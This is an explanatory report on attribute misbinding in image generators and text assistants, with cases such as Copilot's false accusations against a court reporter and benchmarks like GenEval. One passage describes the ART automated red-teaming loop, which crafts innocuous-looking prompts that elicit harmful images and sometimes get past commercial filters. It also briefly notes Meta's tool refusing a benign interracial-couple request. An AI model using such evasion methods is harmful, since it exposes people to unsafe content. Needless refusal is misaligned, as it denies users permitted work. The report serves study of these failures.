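# How misplaced attributes in AI-generated content can turn harmless requests into harmful outputs

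## What misbinding is and how it can make a harmless request harmful

Text-to-image models produce a picture from a written request, or prompt. Sometimes the picture includes everything the prompt mentions but puts one detail on the wrong person or thing. For example, a prompt for a red ball and a brown dog might produce a red dog. Researchers call this an attribute-binding error, or misbinding. Usually the user only has to try again. But occasionally the misplaced detail is blood or a pair of handcuffs, and a harmless request produces a picture that shocks people or defames someone.

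### From words to picture

The two main parts of a text-to-image model are a text encoder, which turns the prompt into lists of numbers, and an image-making network, which uses those numbers to turn random noise into a picture. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) built a typical recent model to study the effect of unsafe training pictures. They trained an image-making network with 1.2 billion parameters to work from the output of an existing text encoder, which they left unchanged.

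The network learns from captioned pictures. In the standard method, as Malakouti and Kovashka explain in *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025), developers add random noise to a picture and train the network to estimate that noise from the noisy picture and its caption. After training on very many pictures, the network can generate a new one from pure noise. It estimates the noise, the program removes some of it, and they repeat this until the picture is clear. Most systems use compressed pictures for both training and generation to save computation. At each generation step, the network also estimates the noise without the prompt, and the program exaggerates the difference between the two estimates to make the picture match the prompt more closely.

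Many systems rely on CLIP, a method for linking pictures to text. In *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation*, Conwell and Ullman (2022) explain that developers train one encoder for pictures and another for text, so that a picture and its caption receive similar lists of numbers. The first version learned from 400 million pairs. This training rewards matching the caption as a whole to the picture as a whole. "A red ball and a brown dog" and "a brown ball and a red dog" contain the same words, so if the numbers capture only a caption's general content, they may be nearly the same for both. According to *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (2022), OpenAI's developers suspected that a weakness like this caused the mix-ups in DALL-E 2, the company's 2022 image generator.

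The words of a prompt influence the picture through attention. At every step, each region of the developing picture draws information from the words in varying amounts. Older models use cross-attention, in which regions draw information from the words. Newer ones use joint attention, in which words and regions attend to one another in a single operation. *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene* (2026) traces the study of binding errors from the first kind of model to the second. In a good picture of the ball and the dog, the region that becomes the ball draws heavily on "red" and the region that becomes the dog does not, but neither kind of attention guarantees this.

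### Binding and its failures

The term "binding" comes from psychology. The brain processes colour, shape and position separately, and the binding problem is how it combines them into one object with the right properties. The psychologist Anne Treisman proposed that attention selects one location at a time and combines the features it finds there. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) applies the idea to models that describe pictures. These models process all parts of a picture at once, with no step that selects a location. They can detect "red" and "sphere" correctly but combine them wrongly.

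In image generation, an attribute (or modifier) is a word or phrase that describes one entity in the request, for example by its colour, clothing, role, injury or ethnicity. Binding means attaching each attribute to the entity it describes. Misbinding is an error in which a requested attribute appears on the wrong entity. Sometimes two attributes swap places. *Food Image Generation on Multi-Noun Categories* (2025) gives the textbook case, in which "a red car and a white house" yields a white car and a red house. Sometimes an attribute spreads to another entity, whether or not the right one also has it. This is usually called leakage.

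Gary Marcus, Ernest Davis and Scott Aaronson noticed misbinding within weeks of getting access to DALL-E 2. *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2* (2022) reports their test of fourteen deliberately hard prompts, with ten pictures generated for each. Five prompts produced at least one fully correct picture, but no prompt produced ten. They observed that a feature named in the prompt generally appeared somewhere in the picture, though "not necessarily on the correct object". The test was very small and the prompts were chosen to find weak spots, so the results can't be used to estimate an error rate for ordinary use.

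*DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* followed a few months later with a more careful design. Each test prompt gave an attribute to one entity and included another that could plausibly have it too. "A fish and a gold ingot" consistently produced a golden fish, while the control prompt, "a fish and an ingot", never did. Across six such pairs of prompts, with twelve pictures per prompt, the shared property appeared in 97.2% of the test pictures and 15.2% of the controls. The controls rule out the explanation that DALL-E 2 simply tended to make fish golden. The high rate again reflects hand-picked prompts.

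Later models follow prompts much better, but the error has persisted through several generations. The survey *Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (2025) lists attribute binding as one of the systematic failures of models whose pictures otherwise look like photographs. *CCG Diffusion* (October 2026) highlights prompts that join two described nouns with "and", where models often fuse the two objects or swap their attributes.

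Several neighbouring errors look similar in a casual count of bad pictures:

- **Omission:** something in the prompt is missing. When Marcus and colleagues asked for a tomato on top of a pumpkin, only two of the ten pictures showed both.
- **Invention:** the picture contains something that the prompt did not ask for or even ruled out. Half of the oil paintings of a couple caught in the rain "with no umbrellas" had an umbrella.
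- **Wrong counts:** a pear cut into seven pieces came out with seven in just one picture of ten.

None of these involves attaching an attribute to the wrong entity, and a fix for one may not help with another, so test designers treat them separately. *FineGRAIN* (2025) scores counting separately from the binding of colour, shape and texture, and *CoBind* (2026) lists omission, swaps and leakage as distinct failures. The failures are harder to tell apart when the entities resemble each other. *Chain-of-Image Generation* (2025) uses the term "entity collapse" for cases such as a prompt for four airmen with different features, where the airmen merge, trade features, or all receive the features of one.

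### The mayor and the magician

The prompt "a mayor shaking hands with a handcuffed stage magician" describes a publicity photograph. The handcuffs are part of the magician's act, and the grammar makes clear that he is the one wearing them. If the model draws both men and the handshake but puts the handcuffs on the mayor, the picture contains every item in the prompt but looks like news of an arrest. If the mayor is a recognisable person, it is a false accusation. If both men wear handcuffs, the attribute has leaked, and the picture is still harmful to the mayor. Leaving out the handcuffs altogether is an omission and does not harm him.

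This is relational harm, which depends on who or what bears the attribute. A man in handcuffs is an ordinary subject for a picture, but this picture is harmful because the man is the mayor. A viewer who has neither read the prompt nor recognised him cannot tell that anything is wrong.

If the blood in "an actor holding a prop knife covered in stage blood, with a bystander watching" moves from the knife to the bystander's face and shirt, the picture shows what looks like a badly injured person. This is visible harm, which a viewer can recognise from the picture alone, as with gore or nudity. The cause is the same as in the mayor example, but a check that looks only at the finished image has visible blood to detect on the bystander and very little to detect on the mayor.

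### Other routes from a harmless request to a harmful picture

A benign prompt is one that neither asks for harmful content nor is written to obtain it. When such a prompt produces a harmful image, misbinding is only one possible cause. The harm can be attributed to misbinding only if the prompt contains the attribute that makes the image harmful and assigns it to someone other than the person who has it in the image.

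Harmful images that come from associations in the training data are often not cases of misbinding. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which the prompt "a person stealing" produced dark-skinned figures. The picture is harmful, but the prompt didn't mention ethnicity, so there was nothing to misplace. The model filled the gap with whatever its training pictures made likely. A commentary in *BMJ Global Health*, *The elephant in the room*, similarly explains stereotyped pictures of Africa as the predictable product of decades of stereotyped photographs.

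Such associations are stronger in pictures of two people than in pictures of one. For *The Male CEO and the Female Assistant*, Wan and Chang (2024) asked DALL-E 3 for pairs such as a CEO and an assistant, without specifying gender. Over 74% of the pictures showed gender bias in who held which occupation. On a scale from 0 (balance) to 100 (complete agreement with the stereotype), pictures of one person scored 10 and pictures of pairs scored 47. A picture of a male CEO and a female assistant contains a binding error only if the prompt asked for a female CEO and a male assistant, so the error can't be identified from the picture alone.

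Ambiguous words are a separate source of trouble. In *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double*, the prompt "a bat is flying over a baseball stadium" produced both the animal and the wooden bat in eleven of twelve pictures, and about 80% of the pictures from seventeen such prompts showed both senses of a word. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025) found that two newer models, Imagen and Flux, generated menstrual cups for the prompt "cup for women". An ambiguous word and an association together turned a request for crockery into a picture that might embarrass the user. The models drew the wrong kind of cup but did not misplace any attributes.

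Some errors arise before the image model receives any text. Many services have a language model rewrite the prompt first, to get better pictures. OpenAI's *Image generation* documentation gives an example with a "gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". In the rewritten prompt, the otter is wearing the scarf. The original could also mean that the cat has it, and the rewriting removed that ambiguity without the user's input. If a user asked for "a mayor shaking hands with a magician in handcuffs", the rewritten prompt could put the handcuffs on the mayor, and an image model with flawless binding would then draw him that way. According to Microsoft's *Prompt transformation* page, customers who run DALL-E 3 on Azure cannot switch the rewriting off, and it can vary from one run to the next. Tests of the image model itself have to work around this step. *Evaluating Compositional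 Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models* (2025) reports a test that explicitly instructed DALL-E 3 to use each prompt exactly as written.

Deliberate misuse is the easiest to tell apart from misbinding, because the harm is already in the request. In *Google's New AI Image Generator Is a Misinformation Superspreader*, Chomnalez and Rubinson (2025) asked Google's Nano Banana Pro to illustrate thirty false claims for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, and the model illustrated all thirty. Such an image can match its prompt exactly, with no attributes misplaced.

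Friedrich and colleagues compared how often safe and hostile prompts produce unsafe pictures. They trained the same model on collections with different shares of unsafe pictures, from none to 9.6%, and tested each version with 1,000 safe prompts and 9,000 hostile ones written to draw out unsafe content. The hostile prompts produced unsafe pictures 18% to 29% of the time, and more often after training on more unsafe pictures. The rate for safe prompts stayed at about 1% whatever the training data, which is no more than the error rate of the automatic classifiers that judged the pictures. This is good evidence that harmless prompts rarely produce visible harm in models of this type, but it has little bearing on relational harm. The classifiers judge a picture by its visible content, so a mayor in handcuffs would probably have passed as safe.

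### Three factors

The chance that a benign prompt ends, by way of misbinding, in harm that the user sees is a product of three probabilities:

P(harm shown) = P(misbinding) × P(harmful, given misbinding) × P(filter misses it, given harmful)

This holds by definition, as long as each factor covers only the cases that the previous one let through. Harm from stereotyped training data or a bad rewrite is additional. The filter in the last factor is mainly an output filter, which checks the finished picture before the user sees it. A prompt filter checks the request before the model draws anything, so it has no reason to block a benign prompt, though it may do so by mistake. For example, DALL-E 2 rejected a caption by Marcus and colleagues about a donkey and an octopus playing tug-of-war, probably because it contained the word "war".

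The factors multiply, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose users enter one million benign prompts, 5% of the pictures contain a misbinding, 1% of those are harmful as a result, and the filter misses 40% of the harmful ones. Then 50,000 pictures have a misplaced attribute, 500 of them are harmful, and users see 200 of the harmful ones.

| Invented scenario, one million benign prompts | Misbound pictures | Harmful pictures | Harmful pictures shown |
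|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point: 5%, 1%, 40% | 50,000 | 500 | 200 |
| Misbinding halved to 2.5% | 25,000 | 250 | 100 |
| Filter misses halved to 20% | 50,000 | 500 | 100 |
| Misbinding halved, but only harmless errors disappear | 25,000 | 500 | 200 |

Halving either the rate of misbinding or the rate of filter misses brings the total down to 100. On this arithmetic alone, a developer could choose whichever is cheaper. Such harm is also hard to study because it is rare. At the starting rates, a test with 1,000 safe prompts, the size that Friedrich and colleagues used, would produce an average of 0.5 harmful pictures.

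The last row of the table describes a method that fixes misplaced colours, such as those that produce red dogs and white cars, but none of the pictures of handcuffed mayors. The share of errors that are harmful rises from 1% to 2%, and users see as many harmful pictures as before. Reducing the first factor can therefore change the middle one, which is this share. The share also varies with the prompts, since misplaced handcuffs can often hurt someone and a misplaced colour rarely can.

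Misplaced attributes also tend to follow the more common arrangement rather than land at random. Malakouti and Kovashka tested this with ten actions, each in a common direction ("cat chasing mouse") and in reverse ("mouse chasing cat"). They automatically scored how well each picture fitted a sentence, from 0 to 100. When they asked for the uncommon direction, pictures from all five standard models fitted the common one better; the cat became the chaser, for instance. DALL-E 3's pictures scored 85 for the common direction and 69 for the requested one, and the older SDXL's scored 80 and 57. Rarity alone does not explain this, because the models managed "mouse chasing boy", which is also rare but has no common counterpart.

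Conwell and Ullman had seen an early sign of the same bias towards familiar scenes. Their 169 participants judged that only about 22% of DALL-E 2's pictures matched simple prompts about relations. The figure was 87% for "child touching a bowl" but 11% for "a monkey touching an iguana".

When an image shows people, the familiar arrangement may be a stereotype. In 2023 Arsenii Alenichev, a social scientist at Oxford, tried to get the image generator Midjourney to produce pictures of Black African doctors treating white children. Michigan Public's *AI was asked to create images of Black African docs* (2023) reports that the program could draw Black African doctors and could draw suffering white children, but failed to combine them. The children were Black in almost every picture, and the doctors were white in 22 of more than 350. Oxford's Ethox Centre describes one of these, in which a prompt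 for a Black doctor and white children produced a white doctor with Black children. The picture included both requested ethnicities but gave each to the wrong people, which is misbinding in the strict sense, and it reproduced the cliché that the prompt was meant to reverse. In the many pictures where everyone was Black, it is harder to tell whether "Black" leaked from the doctors to the children or the program associated the word "African" with Black children. Alenichev did not regard the exercise as a rigorous study, and the Midjourney version dates from May 2023.

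If errors lean this way, the middle factor should be higher for prompts that go against a stereotype, such as a Black police officer leading away a white burglar in handcuffs. It could also be lower than chance for other prompts. Photographs of escape artists in handcuffs are presumably more common than photographs of mayors in them, so a model may be less likely to put the handcuffs on the mayor by mistake.

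## Reported cases in image generators and text assistants

Developers, researchers and journalists have recorded many harmless requests that produced harmful pictures or false accusations. Misplaced attributes explain only some of these cases, and identifying which ones requires both the exact wording of the request and the output.

### Sexualised pictures from innocent prompts

Before releasing DALL-E 3 in 2023, OpenAI let a small group of users try an early version and studied the results. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), the safety document for the release, lists three innocent prompts that occasionally led to suggestive pictures:

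- a close-up of a woman named Sarah with her mouth wide open and her arms folded near her chest, as if shocked
- a person enjoying a picnic in the park, with snacks on a checkered blanket
- two men chasing a woman as she runs away

None of these prompts contains a sexual word. Sarah and the picnicker are alone in their prompts, so they could not have picked up another person's attributes. The chase involves three people, but its prompt contains nothing suggestive that could have moved from one to another. OpenAI blames image models' tendency to sexualise people, which it noticed most in pictures of women. These are therefore cases of association, like the dark-skinned figures that appeared for "a person stealing". They come from the early version. The released version, which has an added classifier, produced such pictures for 0.7% of a set of prompts chosen to provoke them.

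Shane Jones, a principal software engineering lead at Microsoft, reported the same problem in Copilot Designer, the company's image tool derived from DALL-E 3. O'Brien (2024), in *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery*, quotes his complaint that the tool could "add harmful content despite a benign request from the user". Jones gave the example of the prompt "car accident", for which some of the pictures included a sexually objectified woman. He spent three months trying to get Microsoft to deal with the problem. The company sent him to OpenAI, and he posted an open letter to OpenAI on LinkedIn, which he deleted after Microsoft's lawyers demanded it. In March 2024 he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the US Federal Trade Commission.

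The Commission confirmed that it had received the letter and declined to comment further. Microsoft said that it appreciated Jones's testing and had recommended its internal reporting channels. Windows Central's *Demons, Darth Vader mutilating babies, and sexualized women next to car crashes* describes women kneeling in their underwear beside a wreck, and adds that the broadcaster CNBC generated similar images when it tried the tool, so Jones was not the only one to observe them. CNN's *A Microsoft employee warns that the company's AI tool can generate offensive* reports his charge of "systemic issues", but in his letter he describes only "a tendency", which does not indicate how often such images appeared.

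Association is the most likely explanation, given that OpenAI had described the same tendency in the underlying model five months earlier. Misbinding cannot be the cause, because "car accident" mentions no person or clothing. Jones traced the core of the problem to DALL-E 3, but told O'Brien that people who used the model through ChatGPT would not get the same harmful pictures because OpenAI had added different safeguards. If he was right, the two products differed mainly in how much harmful content their filters let through.

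### A deliberate search for failures

Jones and OpenAI's early users found bad pictures by experimenting. *ART* (2024) automated the search. Its name stands for automatic red-teaming, where red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The paper describes a loop between two language models and an image generator. One language model, the Writer, starts from "a pic of a cat" and rewrites it to suit a category of harm, such as violence. The image generator draws the result. The second language model, the Guide, can process pictures as well as text. It receives the picture and its prompt, then suggests changes that would bring the picture closer to the category. The Writer revises the prompt, and the loop repeats for fifty rounds.

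Four automatic detectors then removed every prompt with harmful wording. The researchers generated five pictures from each remaining prompt and ran six more detectors on them. They counted a prompt as a success if any detector flagged any of its five pictures. Each image model received 255 prompts in each of seven categories, with five runs per category. The success rates for three popular, publicly downloadable models were 56.25% for Stable Diffusion 1.5, 57.87% for version 2.1 and 63.31% for the larger Stable Diffusion XL.

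These figures measure how well the search works, not the risk to an ordinary user, because the Writer composed the prompts to get harmful pictures. The prompts are therefore harmless in wording but not benign in the sense used here. In one example, an angry woman holds a knife and fork, and the ketchup staining her face looks like blood. The ketchup was meant to be on her face, so this example involves no misplaced attribute. Another prompt uses the name Eve to get a picture of a naked woman, and a third describes Taylor Swift fighting Kanye West. The researchers did not check their other pictures for misbinding. They also left out the usual safety filters, though a few of their prompts did get unsafe pictures past the filters of DALL-E 3 and Midjourney.

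The team also tested Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 255 ordinary photograph captions, a comparison group that is more informative about everyday use. Each caption was used to generate five pictures, and 16 of the 248 captions that passed the wording check (6.45%) produced at least one flagged picture. The detectors raised 24 flags in total, so between 16 and 24 of the 1,240 pictures (1.3% to 1.9%) were flagged. This is close to the rate of about 1% that Friedrich and colleagues found for safe prompts. Some of the flags may again be false alarms, since the *ART* researchers suspect that their detectors are too sensitive to anything negative in a picture. In both tests, which were quite different, ordinary prompts seldom led to visible harm.

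### Famous faces that the prompt did not name

An image generator can harm a real person without misplacing any attribute if it adds that person to a picture unasked. OpenAI analysed more than 100,000 requests from the DALL-E 3 trial and found public figures in about 3,500 images, less than 2.6%. Most of the concern was about users who requested public figures, but the model occasionally drew one whom the prompt had not named.

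OpenAI's published examples started from prompts that named real people: Kim Jong-un playing the ukulele on a beach in Hawaii, LeBron James as a jockey, and Nelson Mandela in a Black Panther suit. ChatGPT rewrote the prompts to remove the names, so that Kim became "a political leader" and James "a professional basketball player", but the image model still drew public figures. Vaguer requests such as "a famous pop-star" could also produce images of public figures.

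The best explanation is again association, in which the model fills in a general description using a face that often accompanied it in training. In the three examples this undid a safeguard, and the pictures are silly rather than damaging. But someone who asked for "a politician in handcuffs" with nobody in mind could get a recognisable politician in the same way. The result would look just like the misbound mayor, and a model that binds every attribute correctly could still produce it.

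### Ethnicity that spreads from one person to another

The clearest example of a leaked attribute in OpenAI's document is mild. Two prompts described the same dimly lit concert, with a woman playing the violin beside a man strumming a guitar. Neither specified the woman's ethnicity, but one called the man Asian and the other called him African. "Asian" influenced the woman's appearance as well as the man's, while "African" influenced only the man's.

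The prompts differ in a single word, so the comparison works much like the control prompts for the golden fish. If the model preferred Asian violinists in general, it should have drawn them for both prompts. The picture is harmless and still fits the request, which doesn't specify the woman's ethnicity. OpenAI doesn't explain why one word spread and the other did not. The model may have seen many Asian women with violins, so that a nearby "Asian" was enough to lead it to draw one. Testing this would take many more pictures than the one row OpenAI shows for each prompt.

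In another pair, OpenAI added "Japanese" to a description of an elderly gentleman reading a newspaper in a park. Both the man's face and the blurred background changed. Leakage could explain the new background, but the model may instead have learned the settings in which elderly Japanese men are usually photographed.

Reporters found a much more stubborn version in Meta's image generator in April 2024. The Verge, a technology news site, first reported that the tool could not produce an Asian man with a white woman, and CNN tried it the next day. Thorbecke, in *Meta’s AI image generator really struggles with the concept of interracial couples*, describes the results:

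| Request | What the tool drew |
|---|---|
| Asian man with a white wife | An East Asian couple |
| Asian woman with a white husband | An East Asian couple |
| Black woman with a white husband | A Black couple |
| Asian woman and her Caucasian friend | Two Asian women |
| Black woman and her Asian friend | Two Black women |
| Black Jewish man and his Asian wife | A Black man in a yarmulke and an Asian woman, as requested |

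The first five rows show leakage in the strict sense. Each prompt gave the two people different ethnicities, but both people came out with the one mentioned first. Word order may not fully explain this, because the person mentioned second was white in four of the five rows. The word "white" may have little effect on such models, perhaps because captions seldom mention that someone is white. Asking for a white man with an Asian wife, in that order, would help to separate the two explanations. After many attempts, CNN got an image of a white man with an Asian woman and another of a white man with a Black woman, but Thorbecke doesn't give the wording of the prompts.

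The tool may also have learned to generate matching couples. That pattern would have to extend to friends, since the tool made the same error with them. The last row is hard to explain with any simple rule. Meta responded by pointing to an older blog post in which it said it was taking steps to reduce bias.

The tool's repeated failure to depict mixed couples and friendships was unfair to people in them, even though nobody in these pictures looks injured or guilty. The tool misplaced the attribute when requests were specific, but when CNN asked simply for "an interracial couple", it refused to generate anything, probably because a prompt filter reacted to the wording.

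These cases date from 2023 and 2024, and image generators have changed since then. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) introduced a generator that the company called significantly more capable than the DALL-E 3 series and better integrated with its language model. The older cases show what kinds of error can occur but are a poor guide to how often newer models make them.

### False accusations by text assistants

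Text assistants can also attach an attribute to the wrong person, but the attribute seldom comes from the user. The user may only type a name into a search box or receive a notification, and the assistant draws on news articles or its training. Misbinding in text occurs when the answer attributes to one person a crime or act that the material attributes to another. The same false sentence can also result from treating two people with similar names as one person, or from inventing an attribute that no source contains, but these are different errors.

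#### The court reporter

Martin Bernklau is a German journalist who covered trials in Tübingen for decades. In 2024 he typed his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot to see how it would present his articles. Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024) recounts that Copilot described him as an escapee from a psychiatric institution, a convicted child abuser and a conman who preyed on widowers. According to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, these descriptions belonged to defendants in cases he had reported on. One answer described him confessing in court, ashamed and remorseful. Copilot also gave his address and telephone number and, on request, directions to his home.

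The attributes were real and belonged to other people, so this is probably the text equivalent of misbinding. Bernklau suspects that his years of court reporting tied his name to the crimes. Copilot may have mistaken the reporter for the defendant in an article it found during the search. Or its language model may have linked his name with abuse and fraud during training because the words had often appeared together. The sources Copilot cited don't show which happened. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* lists videos about the opening of a Hitler museum, the Nuremberg trials and a footballer singing the national anthem; only the fourth linked video was Bernklau's.

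The error proved hard to remove. Bernklau filed a criminal complaint, but the authorities rejected it because no real person counted as the author of the statements. After a data protection official in Bavaria contacted Microsoft, the accusations disappeared, but they returned a few days later. Heise online explains that providers cannot delete one false statement from a language model the way a search engine can remove a link. They can block material about the person who complains, but according to OpenAI this would block everything about that person, including true statements. Heise online adds that lawyers and judges could face the same problem, since their names also appear in texts about other people's crimes.

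#### Apple's news alerts

Apple's notification summaries, which condense several alerts into one short message, produced a string of errors within a few weeks. Simon Willison (2024), a software developer, understands that the feature runs on the phone, using a language model with about 3 billion parameters, which is very small by current standards. The summaries were also confusing because a false headline appeared under the name of the news organisation that had sent the original.

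| Apple's summary | The story behind it | Likely error |
|---|---|---|
| "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal, comes out as gay" | Apparently a story about the Brazilian player João Lucas Reis da Silva | Attribute moved to another person |
| "Luigi Mangione shoots himself" | News about the man accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson | Unknown |
| "Netanyahu arrested" | The International Criminal Court issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest | Right person, event exaggerated |
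| "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship" | The darts player won his semi-final | Right person, wrong match |

The January 2025 summary about Nadal is the strongest case of misbinding among the four. Nadal is Spanish, but "Brazilian" fits Reis da Silva. BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* identifies the probable source as a story on Reis da Silva's openness about his sexuality, so the summary gave both his nationality and his coming-out to Nadal. HotHardware's *Apple Intelligence Under Fire For Bungling More News Headlines, Apple Responds* adds that the story also involved Nadal. If so, both men were in the text that Apple's model condensed, and the model combined one man's name with the other's description. If Nadal was not in the text, the model must have added his name, much as DALL-E 3 added famous faces.

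The Mangione summary, from December 2024, caused more alarm, but its cause is less clear. The BBC complained to Apple that its name had appeared above a false report that Mangione had shot himself. Thompson was killed in a shooting, so the model may have kept the shooting and the suspect but dropped the victim, making Mangione the target. That would be a misplaced role. The model may equally have invented the suicide attempt from a headline about something else. The original headline could help distinguish these explanations, but its wording is unclear, according to heise online's *False information from Apple Intelligence*.

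The Netanyahu and Littler examples each named the right person, so neither moved an attribute between people. Instead, they reported Netanyahu's arrest warrant as an arrest and Littler's semi-final win as a championship win. A false report that a head of government is under arrest could have serious effects, whereas the darts summary was false for a few hours at most if Littler went on to win. The Netanyahu example is less certain, because it rests on a screenshot that the BBC could not independently verify.

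Reporters Without Borders called on Apple to withdraw the feature. Apple switched off the summaries for news apps, then brought them back in a test version of iOS 26, as heise online's *AI summaries reactivated* reports.

#### The fiddler and his namesake

In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation in Nova Scotia cancelled a concert by the Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac after complaints from members of the public who had seen an AI Overview, the summary that Google generates for a search. According to MacIsaac's lawsuit against Google, as reported by the Canadian Press and carried by CKOM, the summary wrongly listed convictions for sexual assault, luring a child over the internet and assault causing bodily harm, as well as a place on the national sex offender registry. The First Nation later apologised publicly and explained that an AI-assisted search had "mistakenly associated you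 with offences unrelated to you" (Stoddard, 2026, *Ashley MacIsaac Files Lawsuit Against Google For AI Overview Inaccuracy*).

MacIsaac traces the accusations to online articles about another man in Atlantic Canada with the same surname. If he is right, Google's system confused two people. Copilot, by contrast, confused two roles when it attributed to Bernklau the crimes of people he had written about, and a careful reading of any one of his articles would have shown who had done what. A system could process an accurate article about the other man without error and still attach it to the wrong MacIsaac. Better binding within a text would not prevent that. The system would have to check whether two texts concern the same person, for example by comparing first names, ages and occupations.

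MacIsaac is seeking $1.5 million in damages, and no court has yet tested his claims. Google said in December that it uses cases of misread web content to improve its summaries, which fits his account but does not confirm it. The harm went beyond the cancelled concert, as MacIsaac said he feared for his safety when he next went on stage.

### The limits of case reports

Even a long list of such cases would not show how often these errors occur, because calculating a rate also requires a count of the answers and pictures that came out right. Apple has not disclosed how many complaints it received about its summaries, and outsiders can hardly count the summaries because each phone combines different alerts. Four bad headlines in a few weeks could therefore have come from thousands of summaries or from hundreds of millions.

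AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026) tested how Apple's model summarized 70,000 short texts, each with two people in different professions and a pronoun that could refer to either. The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* gives the example of a nurse and a surgeon. A good summary would leave open who "she" is. Apple's model picked one of the two people in 77% of cases, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes, so about half of all the summaries contained a stereotyped assignment that the original text did not support.

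In 900 further texts about other social groups, the model made up a connection 15% of the time. A Google model a third of its size did so 6% of the time, so a small model need not be this unreliable. The texts never settled who the pronoun referred to, so these errors are not misbindings in the strict sense. The percentages also don't apply to everyday notifications, which are rarely written to be ambiguous. But the number of attempts is known, and another team can repeat the test on the next version of the model.

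Case reports also seldom establish a cause. To tell whether an attribute was moved or invented, an investigator needs the material the system worked from, and only the image cases with published prompts come close to providing it. Even in those cases, the system may have rewritten the prompt before passing it to the image model. For text assistants, the best available explanation often comes from the person harmed by the error.

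The reported cases are also a skewed sample. Journalists report the errors that make good stories, and databases of AI incidents then collect their coverage. For example, OECD's *Meta's AI Image Generator Criticized for Racial Bias in Depicting Mixed-Race Couples* (2024) is a database entry compiled from press coverage that includes The Verge's article. Harmless misbindings, such as a red dog that should have been brown, rarely make the news and are nearly absent from these databases, so the share of errors that do harm looks far higher than it is. False statements about obscure people can also go unreported because those people never learn of them. Bernklau discovered the crimes falsely attributed to him because he happened to look himself up, and MacIsaac learned of similar claims about himself only when someone cancelled a concert. A private person might lose a job or a tenancy over such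 a summary and never find out why.

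## Benchmarks that test attributes on objects and written signs

Unlike case reports, benchmarks record how many attempts were made. Researchers write a fixed list of prompts, run each image generator on all of them, and have software judge the pictures. The prompts describe harmless things such as coloured kites and wooden chairs, so the scores help estimate only the first of the three factors, the probability of misbinding. The scores also depend heavily on the judging software.

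### One prompt, two kinds of scorer

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) introduced one of the most widely used tests of this kind. It has 553 prompts, and each model generates four images per prompt. A hundred of the prompts test colour binding. These all follow one template, which asks for a photo of two objects in different colours, such as "a photo of a black kite and a green bear".

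Suppose that a model swaps the colours and draws a green kite and a black bear. GenEval's software checks the picture in four steps:

1. An object detector, a program that finds and outlines the kinds of object it learned in training, searches for a kite and a bear. If either is missing, the picture fails.
2. The software cuts out each object and paints everything outside its outline grey.
3. CLIP compares the cut-out kite with "a photo of a black kite", "a photo of a green kite" and so on through the list of colours, and the best match becomes the kite's colour. The bear goes through the same comparison.
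4. The picture passes only if both colours match the prompt.

Here CLIP should label the kite green and the bear black, so the picture fails. Ghosh and colleagues measured agreement between the colour readings and human judgments on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. On the binding prompts, giving CLIP the cut-outs instead of the whole picture raised agreement from 0.01 to 0.49. Agreement between two people was 0.65.

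The detector can still make mistakes. If an object has holes, its outline may include whatever shows through them, so a black kite with gaps in its frame could be classified as blue because of the sky behind it. The detector was trained on photographs and performs poorly on clip art. It can also mistake one object for another because of the setting. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) shows a correctly drawn toothbrush that the detector labelled as a bird, probably because its training photographs had toothbrushes in bathrooms and birds in the sky. A kite in the sky might be mislabelled for the same reason. A black kite is also a bird of prey, so a model could reasonably draw the bird and fail the test because the detector was looking for the toy.

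The alternative is question answering, in which a vision-language model looks at the picture and answers questions about it. The simplest version has a single question, whether the image shows what the prompt describes, and the score is the probability that the model gives to "yes". Other versions split the prompt into parts. Kamath and colleagues call these parts atoms, and an atom is one object, attribute, count or relation. The kite prompt has four: kite, black, bear and green. Their scoring method, Soft-TIFA, has one question per atom:

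score = mean of P(a₁), P(a₂), …, P(a_N)

Here N is the number of atoms and P(aᵢ) is the probability that the judging model gives to the correct answer about atom i. The ordinary mean estimates the share of atoms that are right. The geometric mean, which is the Nth root of the product, falls steeply when even one atom is wrong, so it comes closer to measuring whether the whole picture is right. If the judge gives 0.98 to each object and 0.05 to each colour in the swapped picture, the ordinary mean is about 0.52 and the geometric mean is about 0.22.

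Question answering can also fail, because the model judging the picture may have a binding problem too and accept a picture with swapped attributes. *GenColorBench* (2025), a benchmark for colour, concluded that vision-language models do not judge it reliably.

*SANEval* (Pramanik, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) combines the two approaches. A language model lists the objects in the prompt with their attributes. A newer type of detector, which accepts any word as a search term, looks for each object and its synonyms. A vision-language model then receives one cut-out at a time and answers an open question such as "What color is the bird?", which doesn't give away the expected answer. A language model compares this answer with the prompt and gives a score from 0 to 1, with partial credit for near misses such as turquoise instead of blue. The picture's score is the average over its objects, and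 a missing object counts as zero.

Even if every reading were correct, these methods would score the same pictures differently:

| Picture | GenEval | Ordinary mean over four questions | SANEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black kite, green bear (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Green kite, black bear (swap) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Green kite, green bear (leakage) | 0 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Black kite, no bear (omission) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

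None of the three scores distinguishes misbinding from omission. GenEval gives every faulty picture zero, the question average gives a swap the same score as a missing bear, and SANEval scores leakage and a missing bear equally. The software for GenEval and SANEval also records what was wrong with each picture, but comparisons between models usually rely on the totals.

### The older standards and evaluator drift

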